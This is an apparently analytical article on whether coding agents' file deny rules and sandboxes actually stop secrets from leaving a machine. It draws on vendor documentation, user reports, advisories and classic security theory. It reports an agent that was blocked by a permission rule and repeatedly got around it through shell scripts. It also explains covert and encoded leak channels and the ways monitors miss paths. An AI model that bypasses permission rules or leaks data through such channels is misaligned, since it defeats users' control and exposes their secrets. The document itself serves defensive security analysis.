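After the Grok Build findings, users asked whether other coding agents did the same. cereblab compared three of them in July, and The Hacker News summarised the results. In October, The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026) reported three further runs on each of the same three products.

| Agent | July comparison, from The Hacker News | October runs by The Stochastic Parrot |
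|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No repository bundle | Version 2.1.270: no canary marker, no bundle |
| Codex | No repository bundle | Version 0.147.0: no canary marker, no bundle |
| Gemini CLI | No bundle while idle; a usage quota cut short the realistic task | Version 0.55.1: no canary marker, no bundle |

The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, planted canary markers in four places and used the same kind of no-read prompt as cereblab. It then searched every recorded request for the markers and for the signature that identifies a git bundle. The only large request outside the model channel came from Codex and carried about 400 KB of usage metrics, with no file contents. The site credits Claude Opus 5 as a judge on the article, which is a possible conflict of interest because the same company makes Claude Code. However, the result rests on simple searches of recorded traffic, which another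 tester could repeat.

The search for markers would miss files uploaded in a git bundle, because Git compresses them and the markers do not show up in the raw traffic. cereblab had to clone the bundle to find the canary. The signature search would catch an upload like Grok Build's, but neither search would catch one like ZCode's, because ZCode's archive was not a git bundle and was encrypted before it left the machine. To catch that, a tester would have to notice an unexplained request of suspicious size. The Stochastic Parrot found no such request, but a 15 KB snapshot like the one Z.ai's server accepted could easily pass for ordinary traffic.

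cereblab's comparison has the advantage that the researcher used the same method that had caught Grok Build's upload, as Live in the Future's *27,800×* describes it. A method that has caught one upload is more convincing when it finds none. The idle test of Gemini is the weakest result in the table. ZCode took its snapshots when a user sent a prompt or a task finished, and neither happens while a client is idle.

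### How much a negative capture shows

A clean capture covers only one version of a program, in one configuration, during one period. Three clean runs also cannot rule out even an upload that happens half the time. If an agent uploaded the project at random in a fraction *p* of its sessions, the chance of three clean runs would be (1 − *p*)³, which stays above 5% until *p* passes about 63%.

Real uploads are unlikely to be random, though. They depend on such things as the type of account, the size of the project and the settings that the vendor's server sends. If an upload needs a condthat the test did not include, repeating the same test won't reveal it. It would be more useful to vary the account, project and task, and to repeat the test after updates. Even an unchanged program may need retesting if its vendor controls uploads from the server, as xAI did. The Stochastic Parrot used one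 prompt on one machine with default settings, and limits its claims to that setup.

### What a positive case leaves open

A single accepted request proves that a client can upload a project. The two cases also show why testers should combine methods. Network traffic shows what left the machine and where it went, if the tester can decrypt it. Files on the disk can identify the contents when the traffic is unreadable, as ZCode's file list did. The client's code can show what triggers an upload and which settings the client reads. A tester watching the network has to work these out by trial and error.

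Evidence about the design can count against a particular explanation, as the Git history counts against the wiki explanation, but it does not show which of the remaining purposes the engineers intended.

The two confirmed cases among the five agents examined also do not show how common such uploads are. ferstar found the archive because a failed upload had taken up space on a laptop with a 256 GB drive. A small snapshot that uploaded at the first attempt would have given him much less reason to look. Testers then chose the best-known rivals, so the five agents are not a representative sample. Even for ZCode and Grok Build, the vendors' records would be needed to count the affected users.

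It is even harder to check what happens to the data later. Z.ai says it did not train models on the uploaded code, but only the company's access logs and training records could confirm that.

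## What documentation, user reports and security advisories show

Few users will capture an agent's network traffic to find out what a deny rule covers, so most must rely on the vendor's documentation. Coverage differs considerably between products. Claude Code and Codex let the user deny access to files in their permission settings. Cursor and Docker's agent rely mainly on an ignore file, a list of files the agent should not see. Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has both an ignore file and permission rules.

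The table compares Anthropic's documentation on permissions, OpenAI's *Permissions*, Cursor's *Ignore files* (with later explanations from Cursor's staff), Google's *Ignoring files* and *Policy engine*, and Docker's account of its ignore file. Vendors revise these often, so each column gives the 2026 date of the version it describes. "Unstated" marks a point that the vendor's documentation on file rules does not cover. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task.

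| Route to a denied file | Claude Code, 31 Oct | Codex, 2 Jul | Cursor, 9 Sep | Gemini CLI, 8 Jul and 14 Aug | Docker's agent, 26 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tools | Yes; "best-effort" for reads | Unstated; the rules govern local commands | Yes | Only tools "that support this feature" | Yes |
| Shell commands that name the file | Yes, if the client recognises them | Yes, in the sandbox | Only in the sandbox | Only if a rule matches the command's text | No |
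| Child processes | Only in the sandbox | Yes, in the sandbox | Only in the sandbox | Unstated | No |
| Subagents | Rules can block a subagent; its file access is unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Yes; the client checks each action | Unstated |
| Tool servers' own reads | Unstated | No; separate controls | No | Unstated | No |
| Background jobs | Only in the sandbox, as child processes | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
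| Indexing | Unstated | Unstated | Yes in May; not mentioned in September | Unstated | Unstated |
| Telemetry and uploads | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

Only the last row applies to uploads like those of Grok Build and ZCode, and no vendor supplies the information for it. Users of the five products therefore have no written promise that denied files won't be sent to the vendor. That doesn't show that the products send them, and captures of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI found no such upload. Cursor has come closest to making such a promise. Kellermann, in *Excluding files from AI*, quoted its statement that it would make "a best effort" to keep ignored files out of requests, and asked whether that meant there was no guarantee. Cursor's staff confirmed that it did, though they considered the ignore file fairly robust in practice.

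Some of the other gaps in the documentation are less worrying than they look. An operating-system sandbox normally binds a process for as long as it runs, so a background job that starts inside Codex's sandbox should stay there, though OpenAI does not mention this. Google's *Shell tool* says that the tool returns the process IDs of any background jobs a command starts, so Gemini CLI's client can at least identify them. Anthropic's page on permissions does not discuss what a tool server reads directly, but Anthropic states elsewhere that these servers run with the user's full access, so they can read any file the user can.

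### Defaults and boundaries

Docker states the limits most plainly of the five. It calls its ignore file a "strong default" that keeps sensitive files out of the agent's view, but says it is not a boundary against an agent actively trying to reach them. It tells users who need a boundary to restrict the shell or run the agent in a sandbox.

Docker also turns the ignore file into permission rules, which appear in the user's list of rules. These rules are weaker than the check inside the file tools because they compare the text of a request as the model wrote it, so a different spelling of the same location can get past them. The file tools work out the real location first. A user cannot tell from the list alone which of the two checks will apply.

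Anthropic makes a similar distinction for rules about shell commands. A rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces, but Anthropic says it "isn't a security boundary around the program". Anthropic's file rules cover more than Docker's. They apply to the commands described earlier, files that the user mentions in a prompt, and the open file that a connected editor shares with the agent.

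Anthropic has extended this coverage gradually. Version 2.1.257 of Claude Code began checking files that a command takes as redirected input, and version 2.1.290 began checking pasted images. Before version 2.1.268, a rule written with a path through a linked folder did not protect the same file at its real path. Users of older versions therefore have less protection than the current documentation describes.

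Codex instead has the operating system enforce denials on local commands, but OpenAI says this does not cover tool servers, app connectors, browser use, the cloud version of Codex, or commands the user has approved to run with wider access. When a denial uses a broad pattern, Codex on Linux and Windows may need to find the matching files before the sandbox starts, and users can cap how many folder levels it searches. A copy of secrets.env below that level would presumably stay readable. OpenAI does not say what happens to a matching file that a command creates later.

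Cursor's documentation was out of date for part of 2026. The help page says that terminal commands run outside Cursor's file controls and may still read ignored files. In June, a user evaluating Cursor for his company found that the sandbox did stop commands from reading these files. He asked in *Documentation feedback*, a thread on Cursor's forum, whether he could rely on this. A staff member explained that the built-in tools always check the ignore file, but that it applies to terminal commands only when they run inside the sandbox. He offered to add this distinction to the documentation, but the September version of the help page still lacked it.

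The user asked because his company's security approvals had to rest on documented behaviour, and a forum reply was a poor substitute. Cursor's *Permissions* lists separate rules for the terminal agent's file reads, shell commands and calls to tool servers, but does not say whether denying a read also limits shell commands and tool calls.

### Rules that have no effect

A user can also write a rule that has no effect. Someone moving to Claude Code from Cursor might bring an ignore file, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code does not use one. Claude Code also accepts file rules for certain tools, including the one that creates files, but never applies them. The user has to write them as read or edit rules instead.

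Google warns that policies stored with a project currently have no effect in Gemini CLI, and that an underscore in a tool server's name can make rules about that server fail silently. Gemini CLI also checks who can change the folder that holds an administrator's policies, and ignores those policies if the folder fails the check. This protects against tampering, but it can leave the machine with fewer restrictions than the administrator intended.

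Codex's newer permission settings do not combine with its older ones. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains an old sandbox setting, Codex generally applies that setting instead of the user's chosen profile, including the profile's rules denying access to files.

Claude Code users can install mods, add-ons that take part in permission decisions. A mod can approve a call that an active deny rule would otherwise block. A business login or organisation-managed settings prevent this by default, so it mostly affects individual developers who have installed such a mod.

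Products also differ in what they do when they cannot enforce a rule. Codex refuses to run a command if the operating system's sandbox cannot apply the chosen policy. Cursor's sandbox applied the ignore file in projects that used Git, but ran commands in other projects without applying it. A July user report, *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, describes this behavior. Cursor's staff confirmed that it was intended. They explained that without a Git repository to mark the project's boundaries, the client might have to search a whole home directory for files to block.

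The user accepted that reason but objected to the lack of a warning. He proposed that the sandbox should fail to start, with a message explaining why, since otherwise people would believe that the ignore file protected them. Some commands would then stop working in folders where they now run, but users would know from the error that protection is missing.

### What users ran into

On 25 November, Bell Main (2026) described in *Claude Code deny rules* a rule that applied to the wrong repository. She was building a security training project in two repositories, one for code and one for teaching material, and each had a folder with the same name. She had denied edits to the folder in the code repository, but had written its path relative to the current folder. When the session moved to the other repository, the rule blocked edits to the folder there, where the work had to be done, and no longer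 protected the one in the code repository. A rule against reading the code repository's secrets file had the same fault.

When the editing tool blocked a change, the agent said it would make the same change through the shell. Bell Main, who had misread the cause of the block, told the agent she had fixed the permissions and it should carry on. The agent was later blocked again and got around the block more than once before it stopped and wrote, "I should have asked first." Its workaround was a script that opened the files itself, which file rules do not cover.

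Claude Code had worked as documented. The rule was relative to the current folder, and it applied to the editing tool but not to the shell. Bell Main thought changing one character would fix the rule, but she put it off until she could test the change in a fresh session, with edits and shell writes from several folders. Waiting was wise because a misplaced rule stops protecting a file without any warning.

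A Cursor user ran into the same split between tools in the spring. He reported in *Agent editing files with shell/python* that the file tools refused every file in his project, while the terminal could read and change all of them. Several layers could have refused the requests. The agent investigated and ruled out the ignore file. Cursor's staff blamed the sandbox, but turning it off did not help. The user eventually found that a pattern in an ignore file matched the whole project, and removing it solved the problem.

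Built-in tools can also enforce ignore rules inconsistently. Early in 2026, another user reported in *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool* that Cursor's search tool returned text from a file that its reading tool would not open. Cursor confirmed the bug. By June, its staff were saying that all the built-in tools, including search, checked the ignore file, so Cursor had probably fixed the bug by then.

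Cursor's default protections are less clear, because its help page and its staff describe them differently. The help page says that Cursor ignores common secrets files by default and leaves files on Git's ignore list out of the AI's context. In the undated thread *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, however, staff say that both lists apply only to indexing and that the agent's reading tool does not follow them. If that was still true in September, a user who trusted the help page and wrote no ignore file would have had no protection for secrets.env.

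Users can also mistake the indexing setting for a limit on what the agent can read. In *Cursor now scans my entire hard drive (MacOS)*, a user had opened a folder containing several projects and found the agent searching far beyond it. The only relevant setting he could find was for indexing. Cursor's staff replied that this setting did not affect the agent's searches, and that agents can read anything the user's account can. Cursor had no built-in control to keep the agent inside the project, and staff advised him to open a narrower folder and use macOS to block access to the others.

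In *Sandbox .cursorignore bypass*, Cursor's staff acknowledged that, even with the sandbox on, the ignore file protected a file in the project folder but not the old copies in Git's database. They called this a coverage gap that they meant to close, and described the ignore file and sandbox together as "a strong guardrail rather than a hard boundary". They recommended keeping the most sensitive values out of committed history.

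Rules that block too much are also a problem, because users weaken them. A user of Antigravity, Google's newer coding agent, complained in *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules* that the terminal sandbox blocked files on Git's ignore list, including packages his program needed to run, even though he had set the agent to allow them. One of his workarounds was to disable the ignore list between commits.

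At most, each of these reports shows that something can happen in one setup. They don't show how often it happens, since people whose rules work have little reason to post. Some reports don't establish what happened. In August, xfox wrote in *Antigravity CLI workspace permission vs. .env permission* that Antigravity had read a secrets file without asking, despite a rule that required a prompt. Google's staff tried the same thing and got the prompt every time. xfox then posted a test case in which a script loads the file itself. If the agent had read the file that way, the rule on the file tool might not have applied, and the report would be another example of such rules not covering child processes.

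### Start-up programs and misleading approvals

Security researchers found two further problems in 2026 that affected several vendors. In September, Manifold Security reported that some agents, on opening a project, started helper programs that ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Cursor and Goose had fixed the flaw and that Anthropic had fixed one form of it. It lists a second form in Claude Code, and the flaws in Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes, as still open on 1 September.

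The other problem was misleading prompts for approving edits. In July, *GhostApproval*, by the security firm Wiz, described prompts that showed a harmless change within the project when the agent was about to write to a sensitive file elsewhere. Wiz had reported this to six vendors. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released a fix by the time Wiz published, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. Anthropic disputed that the behaviour was a vulnerability in Claude Code.

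### Whose threat model?

Anthropic replied that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model sets out what a product is meant to protect, against whom, and which people and programs it trusts. Forkast quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Code users must confirm that they trust a folder before starting a session there. In Infosecurity Magazine's summary, Anthropic also argued that a user who trusts the folder and approves the edit is responsible for that decision.

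This position has some merit because, without a sandbox, a project's tests and build scripts run with the user's full access. Someone who trusts a hostile project has therefore already exposed more than a single misleading prompt would expose. A vendor that treats a project as hostile after the user has trusted it would have to restrict much of what makes the agent useful.

But the argument relies on an approval the user gave based on false information. The prompt is there to let the user judge one particular action, and a user can't take responsibility for a change to a file that the prompt did not show. Trusting a folder is also weak evidence that the user would approve changes to files outside it. If that trust were enough to approve every later action, Claude Code would not need to ask about individual edits. Wiz has the better case on this point, even if the user had already decided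 to trust the project.

In practice, Anthropic moved towards the other vendors. It told reporters that it had added a warning in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, although Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Its October documentation describes a stronger measure. When Claude asks to edit a file that is really a link to another, the editing tools refuse and direct Claude to the real file. Anthropic could make these changes without accepting that the original behaviour was a vulnerability.

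The classification still matters to users because companies use the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities to decide what to update. Amazon's and Cursor's fixes came with entries in that catalogue, but a change that a vendor regards as an ordinary improvement is easier to miss. Vendors also do not always announce the flaws they fix. For the start-up flaw, paddo found no mention in Claude Code's changelog and no advisory from Cursor. xAI had closed an earlier report of the same flaw as "informative", and Grok Build was still unpatched in September.

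The same choice decides which cells of the table count as gaps. If a deny rule is meant only to stop an agent from opening a file by accident, Docker's ignore file is enough, and the shell is a documented limit rather than a flaw. Bell Main's agent went beyond that case just to finish its task, though nobody had attacked it or told it to evade the rule. If the rule is also meant to hold when a project contains hostile instructions or code, child processes, start-up helpers and misleading prompts all count as gaps.

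The row on telemetry and uploads matters most to a user who wants to keep a password from the vendor, because that user is also guarding against the vendor's client. The five vendors' documentation on file rules does not treat the client as a possible threat, so a client could upload secrets.env without breaking any documented rule.

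## Theory: what complete coverage would require

By the mid-1970s, computer security researchers had worked out what a check must cover to stop a program that tries to get around it. They were writing about time-sharing machines, on which many people ran programs at once, but their conditions apply equally to a coding agent running on the same machine as a file it should not send.

### Every access, without exception

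Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reports a panel's work on how people with different security clearances could share one US Air Force computer. It assumes that one of the users is malicious and can run any program. Commercial systems of the time could not withstand such a user because their designers had expected only mistakes and built the controls to "contain accidents or errors".

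The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson requires that nobody can tamper with this mechanism, that every reference goes through it, and that it is small enough for people to verify that it meets the first two requirements.

Anderson applies these requirements to a Honeywell computer. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check turned off. Anderson considers the whole operating system too large to verify as the monitor, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The released code of Grok Build is longer still, so by the same standard that client would also be too large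 to verify.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called the second requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The coding agents that started a project's helper programs on opening a folder, before any approval prompt, violated the principle at start-up. Saltzer and Schroeder are also skeptical of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since. An approval prompt that lets the user turn off future prompts leads to this kind of reuse.

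They also advise designers to list what a program may do and refuse the rest. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and the user soon notices. A list of forbidden things, such as a set of deny rules, usually fails by letting something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. When Bell Main's rule applied to the wrong repository, she noticed the work it blocked there, but nothing alerted her that the intended folder had lost its protection.

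### Paths and checks

Complete mediation can be written as a relation between two sets. Let *P* be the set of paths by which a file's contents can reach the network. Each path is a series of steps, such as opening the file, passing its text to another program and sending it. Let *C* be the set of paths on which a rule checks at least one step. The rule can protect the file only if

*P* ⊆ *C*

which means that every path in *P* is also in *C*. One unchecked path is enough for a leak, however many others the rule blocks.

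This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The check must also recognise the forbidden file and be able to stop the step before it takes effect. Docker's permission rules, for example, can miss a location that is spelled differently.

For secrets.env, write *t* for the file-reading tool, *s* for shell commands and the jobs they leave running, *h* for the helper programs that the client starts, and *u* for the client's upload channel. Split *s* into *s*₁, the commands that visibly name the file, and *s*₂, all the others. Then:

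- *P* = {*t*, *s*₁, *s*₂, *h*, *u*}
- With a deny rule alone, *C* = {*t*, *s*₁}, which leaves *s*₂, *h* and *u* unchecked.
- With the same rule and a sandbox around shell commands, *C* = {*t*, *s*₁, *s*₂}, which leaves *h* and *u*.

The user can close the remaining gap by adding checks, which enlarges *C*, or by removing paths, which shrinks *P*. Running the whole client in a container without secrets.env removes every path that starts at that file, without relying on checks to recognise those paths. But if Git holds older copies of the password, *P* also includes any paths that start at those copies.

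*P* can also change from day to day, as it did when xAI used its server to switch off *u*. The condition must therefore hold for every setting the client might receive.

Nobody could list every way programs might pass data to one another, but every path begins when some process reads a copy of the file and ends when some process sends data out. A check on all reads, or on all sends, therefore covers paths nobody has thought of. This is why an operating-system limit on opening a file protects it better than a longer list of suspicious commands.

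### Can a client enforce a rule on itself?

If a vendor made its upload code check the user's deny rules, *u* would nominally be in *C*. But the check and the upload would be part of the same program, and a bug, an update or a setting from the server could make the upload skip the check.

Anderson writes that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become "part of the security apparatus" and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In later terms, they belong to the trusted base, the components that must behave correctly for a protection to hold. A client that enforces its own deny rules is therefore in the trusted base. This is acceptable to a user who worries about the model's mistakes, but a user who wants to keep a password from the vendor has to trust the vendor's program to withhold it.

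The panel had a similar worry about manufacturers. Anderson writes that if the manufacturer maintains and improves the software, nobody can certify that it contains no trap door, a hidden way past the controls. The panel wanted people with security clearances to write the security functions in a secure environment. Users of a coding agent that updates itself have no such assurance.

Even a program that isn't malicious can misuse its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

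According to Hardy, the compiler went wrong because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given request. A coding agent's client is in a similar position. It opens files under the developer's account, whether for the developer's task or the vendor's purposes, and the operating system cannot distinguish the two. The comparison is only partial, because someone misdirected the compiler, whereas Grok Build's uploader did what its code was written to do. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a project file is a closer match to the compiler.

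Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have held one for its statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging output. The user could not have supplied one for the billing file without permission to write to it. An uploader that received capabilities only for files the user had chosen to share could not open secrets.env. But if the client hands out the capabilities, the user still has to trust the vendor's code.

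The solution is to put the check outside the client. Anderson's requirements allow part of the system to be trusted, as long as that part is small and can be verified. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and places the monitor on the host. It treats the agent and its model as untrusted, and guarantees that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes through the monitor, even if the agent is fully hostile.

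That guarantee assumes that the monitored channels are the only ones to the outside, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the model's provider does not collude with the attacker. The last assumption is needed because KAIROS treats the connection to the provider as internal. The guarantee therefore does not cover the connection that matters most to a user who wants to keep secrets.env from the provider. Hempel and colleagues point out that running the model inside the virtual machine removes the need for the assumption about the provider.

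A client's own rules therefore cannot protect a file from the client's vendor, but a check outside the client can, at least for the channels it examines.

### Judging a command by its text

There is a mathematical limit to bringing *s*₂ into *C* by having the client analyse commands more cleverly. No checker can read any script and always tell correctly whether running it would open secrets.env. For any program that only calculates, someone could write a script that runs the calculation and then opens the file. That script opens secrets.env if and only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that was always correct could also tell whether any calculation would ever finish. A result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 shows that no general procedure can do that.

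A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could settle the question by trying every state the machine can reach, but this would take far too long. In practice, the text of a coding agent's command also often doesn't show what the command will do. A test run's behaviour depends on the project's files, the installed packages and perhaps data from the network, all of which can change after the check.

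A client that checks commands by their text must therefore block some safe ones, allow some unsafe ones, or supervise them as they run. Claude Code's deny rule allows some unsafe ones. Supervision, for example by an operating-system sandbox, avoids the mathematical limit because it doesn't require predicting what a command will do.

The limit applies to a procedure that must handle every program, so particular programs can still be proved safe. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof that it obeys a policy. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program and then doesn't need to monitor it. This approach is better suited to a program that many people will run for years than to a script that an agent writes and uses once.

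A simpler method is to admit only simple commands that are known to be harmless and refuse everything else. If the list is right, this method is sound, meaning that it never admits a forbidden action. But it would make the agent less useful, because it would refuse common tasks such as running tests and installing packages. Hempel and colleagues measured this kind of loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with planted malicious instructions. Under a strict version of their monitor, which refused everything it could not confirm its policy allowed, an agent completed 42.7% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for an agent with no defence. Their monitor judges file and network operations rather than command text, so the loss from a text checker could be quite different.

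### A leak through the bill

Even if every forbidden channel is checked, a program can still leak data through the permitted ones. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service, a program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is to let the service use the data while preventing it from passing the data to the service's owner. Lampson notes that a customer who gets wrong answers has evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

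Some of the leaks Lampson lists are easy to picture, such as a service writing the customer's data to a file in its owner's directory. The bill is a subtler leak. The service can encode data in the amounts it charges, and the customer cannot block the bill because the owner must receive a copy. Lampson estimates that a restricted format could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" per bill, but that eliminating it would take much stronger measures.

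If the service can freely choose the last two digits of each bill, those digits can take 100 values, so each bill can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A random 12-character password drawn from an alphabet of 64 contains 72 bits, so eleven ordinary-looking bills could transmit it.

A coding agent with a cloud model can leak data through the model channel, which must stay open because the vendor has to receive the conversation for the agent to work. The conversation has no restricted format, so it can carry a secret such as a password. In cereblab's test with the 12 GB repository, the model channel carried only 192 KB, but that is enough for about 16,000 passwords of 12 bytes each. A filter could search the outgoing text for a password, but it would miss an encoded version.

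Lampson considers forbidding the service to call any other program, which would work but is impractical. A milder rule requires any untrusted program the service calls to be confined too, which is why a sandbox has to extend to child processes. He also proposes that the customer determine the contents of the bill, for example by calculating the charge from published prices. The service may then reject the job but cannot choose the figures. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent would be a trusted program, outside the vendor's control, that builds each request to the model from files the user has approved.

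Lampson also describes covert channels, which are not meant to carry information. For example, a service could send a message by varying the load it puts on the computer, and another program could read the message from the changes in speed. He thinks that the number of channels is finite but doubts that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. In the model's terms, nobody can be certain of having listed all of *P*. Where blocking a covert channel would take too many resources, he suggests limiting how much information it can carry.

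### What a monitor can learn from one run

Information flow also remains a problem when the monitor observes every channel. Schneider asks which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor observes only the steps so far in a single run. It can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy judges each run separately and every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, after which no later step can make the run acceptable. These policies are called safety properties. "No process opens secrets.env" is one, because the attempt to open the file is itself the violation.

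"Nothing about the password leaves the machine" is not a safety property, because detecting a violation can require comparing several runs. Let the secret *x* be 0 or 1, and let the program send a message *y* that is also 0 or 1. If all four combinations of *x* and *y* can occur, and *y* does not depend on *x*, the message reveals nothing. If only (0, 0) and (1, 1) can occur, the message reveals the secret completely. Yet each run of this leaky program could also have come from the harmless one, so a monitor that judges each run separately and accepts every run of the harmless program must also accept every run of the leaky one.

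A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy that rules out the leak. Schneider's example is a two-state monitor that allows everything until the program reads a file, then stops the program if it tries to send. This prevents the program from sending what it read, but it also blocks harmless messages. If an agent's tests load secrets.env, a version of this policy for that file would stop the client from sending the model even the words "all tests passed".

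The stricter policy also depends on recognising every way of sending a message, because an unrecognised one is a path outside *C*. Schneider warns that there may be many such ways, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

Monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, because a monitor cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds this limitation to the theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A log of what a background process has already sent would help an investigator but would not protect the file.

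The information-flow argument rules out a promise that nothing about a file will ever leak. Users can often settle for a weaker guarantee. For example, if the tests can run with a dummy password, users can keep the real one out of the agent's reach altogether, and a plain ban on reading it is enough.

A designer can also claim completeness for a stated list of channels, as Lampson does when he treats his examples as a sufficient list for the sake of argument. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), which concerns malicious instructions that persist in an always-running agent, assigns each listed kind of action to one checkpoint and refuses any kind not on the list. A reviewer can then compare the program with the list. The paper also names what escapes the checkpoints, including the state of browser plug-ins. Users can evaluate a claim of completeness only if it states what it covers.

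### What partial coverage is worth

A rule that covers only some paths can still prevent accidental exposures. If *w*ᵢ is the share of accidental exposures that would happen through path *i*, the rule prevents a share equal to the sum of *w*ᵢ over the paths in *C*. For example, if 90% of accidental exposures came through the file-reading tool, a deny rule on that tool alone would prevent that 90%, but the same rule might prevent nothing against someone who can choose the path.

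Saltzer and Schroeder accept that such features are useful, since they can make it likely that any remaining breach is deliberate. But they write that "it would be a mistake to claim that such systems provide any security."

The distinction between accidents and attacks is less clear for coding agents. Bell Main's agent was only trying to finish its task, but an agent that tries a second path after failing on the first gets past partial coverage much as an attacker would. Whenever the agent can try again, a rule will therefore prevent a smaller share of accidents than the share calculated from the *w*ᵢ. An automatic upload does not depend on chance either. If the client sends the repository in every session, a rule on the file-reading tool does not reduce the upload.

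### Why proofs assume that everything reaches the gate

Several recent designs place a gate between an agent and the outside world, and include proofs that the gate never releases a forbidden action. The proofs usually assume that every action reaches the gate. A proof about a gate can hardly avoid this assumption, because it covers only how the gate responds to the requests it receives. Whether any actions bypass the gate depends on the machine where it is installed.

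This is why a proof can assume nothing about the agent but still depend on many assumptions about its surroundings. The guarantees in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) hold even if the agent is hostile or only pretends to follow its rules, but they require every effect to be a network, file or program-execution event that passes the gate before it happens. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) lists seven such assumptions for its computer-checked theorems. A client that checks every call and then executes it itself satisfies the assumption of complete mediation, but the assumption fails if the agent also runs an unmonitored browser.

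The gate also needs accurate information about what it is judging. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states this as a separate obligation, because its gate decides from recorded facts, such as whether an email depends on a sensitive file. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) relies on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. It argues that permissions should cover effects rather than tool names, since a tool's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

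Testing the check cannot show that every action goes through it. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out that records of the checked path look the same whether a run was safe or an action bypassed the check unseen. cereblab's first monitor, which missed the upload, had this weakness. Anderson similarly notes that if a team hired to break into a system fails, the system's security is unknown.

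Someone therefore has to make the assumption true on the actual machine. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) relies on isolation for this, and the isolation must leave the agent no other way to act. Khan (2026) built a gate that holds an agent's actions until someone approves them. Khan's paper, *Stop Means Stop*, calls complete mediation an obligation, "not a theorem", and compares several ways of meeting it.

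| Method | What it covers | What it leaves out | What happens to a forgotten path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap each tool so that it asks the gate first | The tools that developers have wrapped | Any tool they forgot | It works, unchecked |
| Search the code for unwrapped tools | Direct calls to known functions | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside outside libraries | It works, unchecked, if the search misses it |
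| Let the process reach only the gate over the network | The process's network traffic | Files, shared memory and messages between local programs | It fails with an error |
| Have the operating system refuse other channels by default | File writes, local messages and shared memory | Any channel the limits do not cover | It fails with an error if the limits cover it |

The last column shows the strongest argument for using the operating system. Without it, if developers forget to wrap a tool, the tool's actions go ahead unnoticed. If the operating system blocks every route except the gate, the unwrapped tool produces an error the first time it runs, and the developers can fix the oversight. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default to the routes around the gate.

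Khan's methods would leave two gaps in protecting secrets.env. His demonstration of per-folder limits restricts where a tool may write but not what it may read, so the user would still have to block reads of the file or keep it off the machine. His network isolation tests used scripted agents with no live model, so he could cut off every outside connection. A coding agent that uses a cloud model needs one connection to stay open, and that connection could leak the file's contents, as the bill could in Lampson's example.

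## Experiments on where permission checks sit

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested the permission checks of widely used coding agents. *Ring-0 by Default* examined where each check happens, and *ParseGap* compared what a client approves with what the command then does. Both tested assumptions that deny rules depend on, though neither measured files leaving a machine.

### A checklist from operating systems

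Li and colleagues observe that a coding agent now manages files, programs, network connections and saved sessions, much as an operating system does. They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks, such as file permissions and memory limits, and searched product documentation, source code and research papers for the counterpart of each one in agents. Because the list came from textbooks, they could also record which mechanisms agents lack, which a list based on known attacks would tend to miss.

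Li and colleagues found 11 mechanisms that work in essentially the same way in agents. Another 26 were degraded, meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses. A further 65 were missing, and 14 existed in such a different form that the usual reasoning about them no longer applies. They consider "degraded" the most dangerous category because the system looks protected. By their definition, a deny rule on secrets.env that a shell command can bypass would be degraded.

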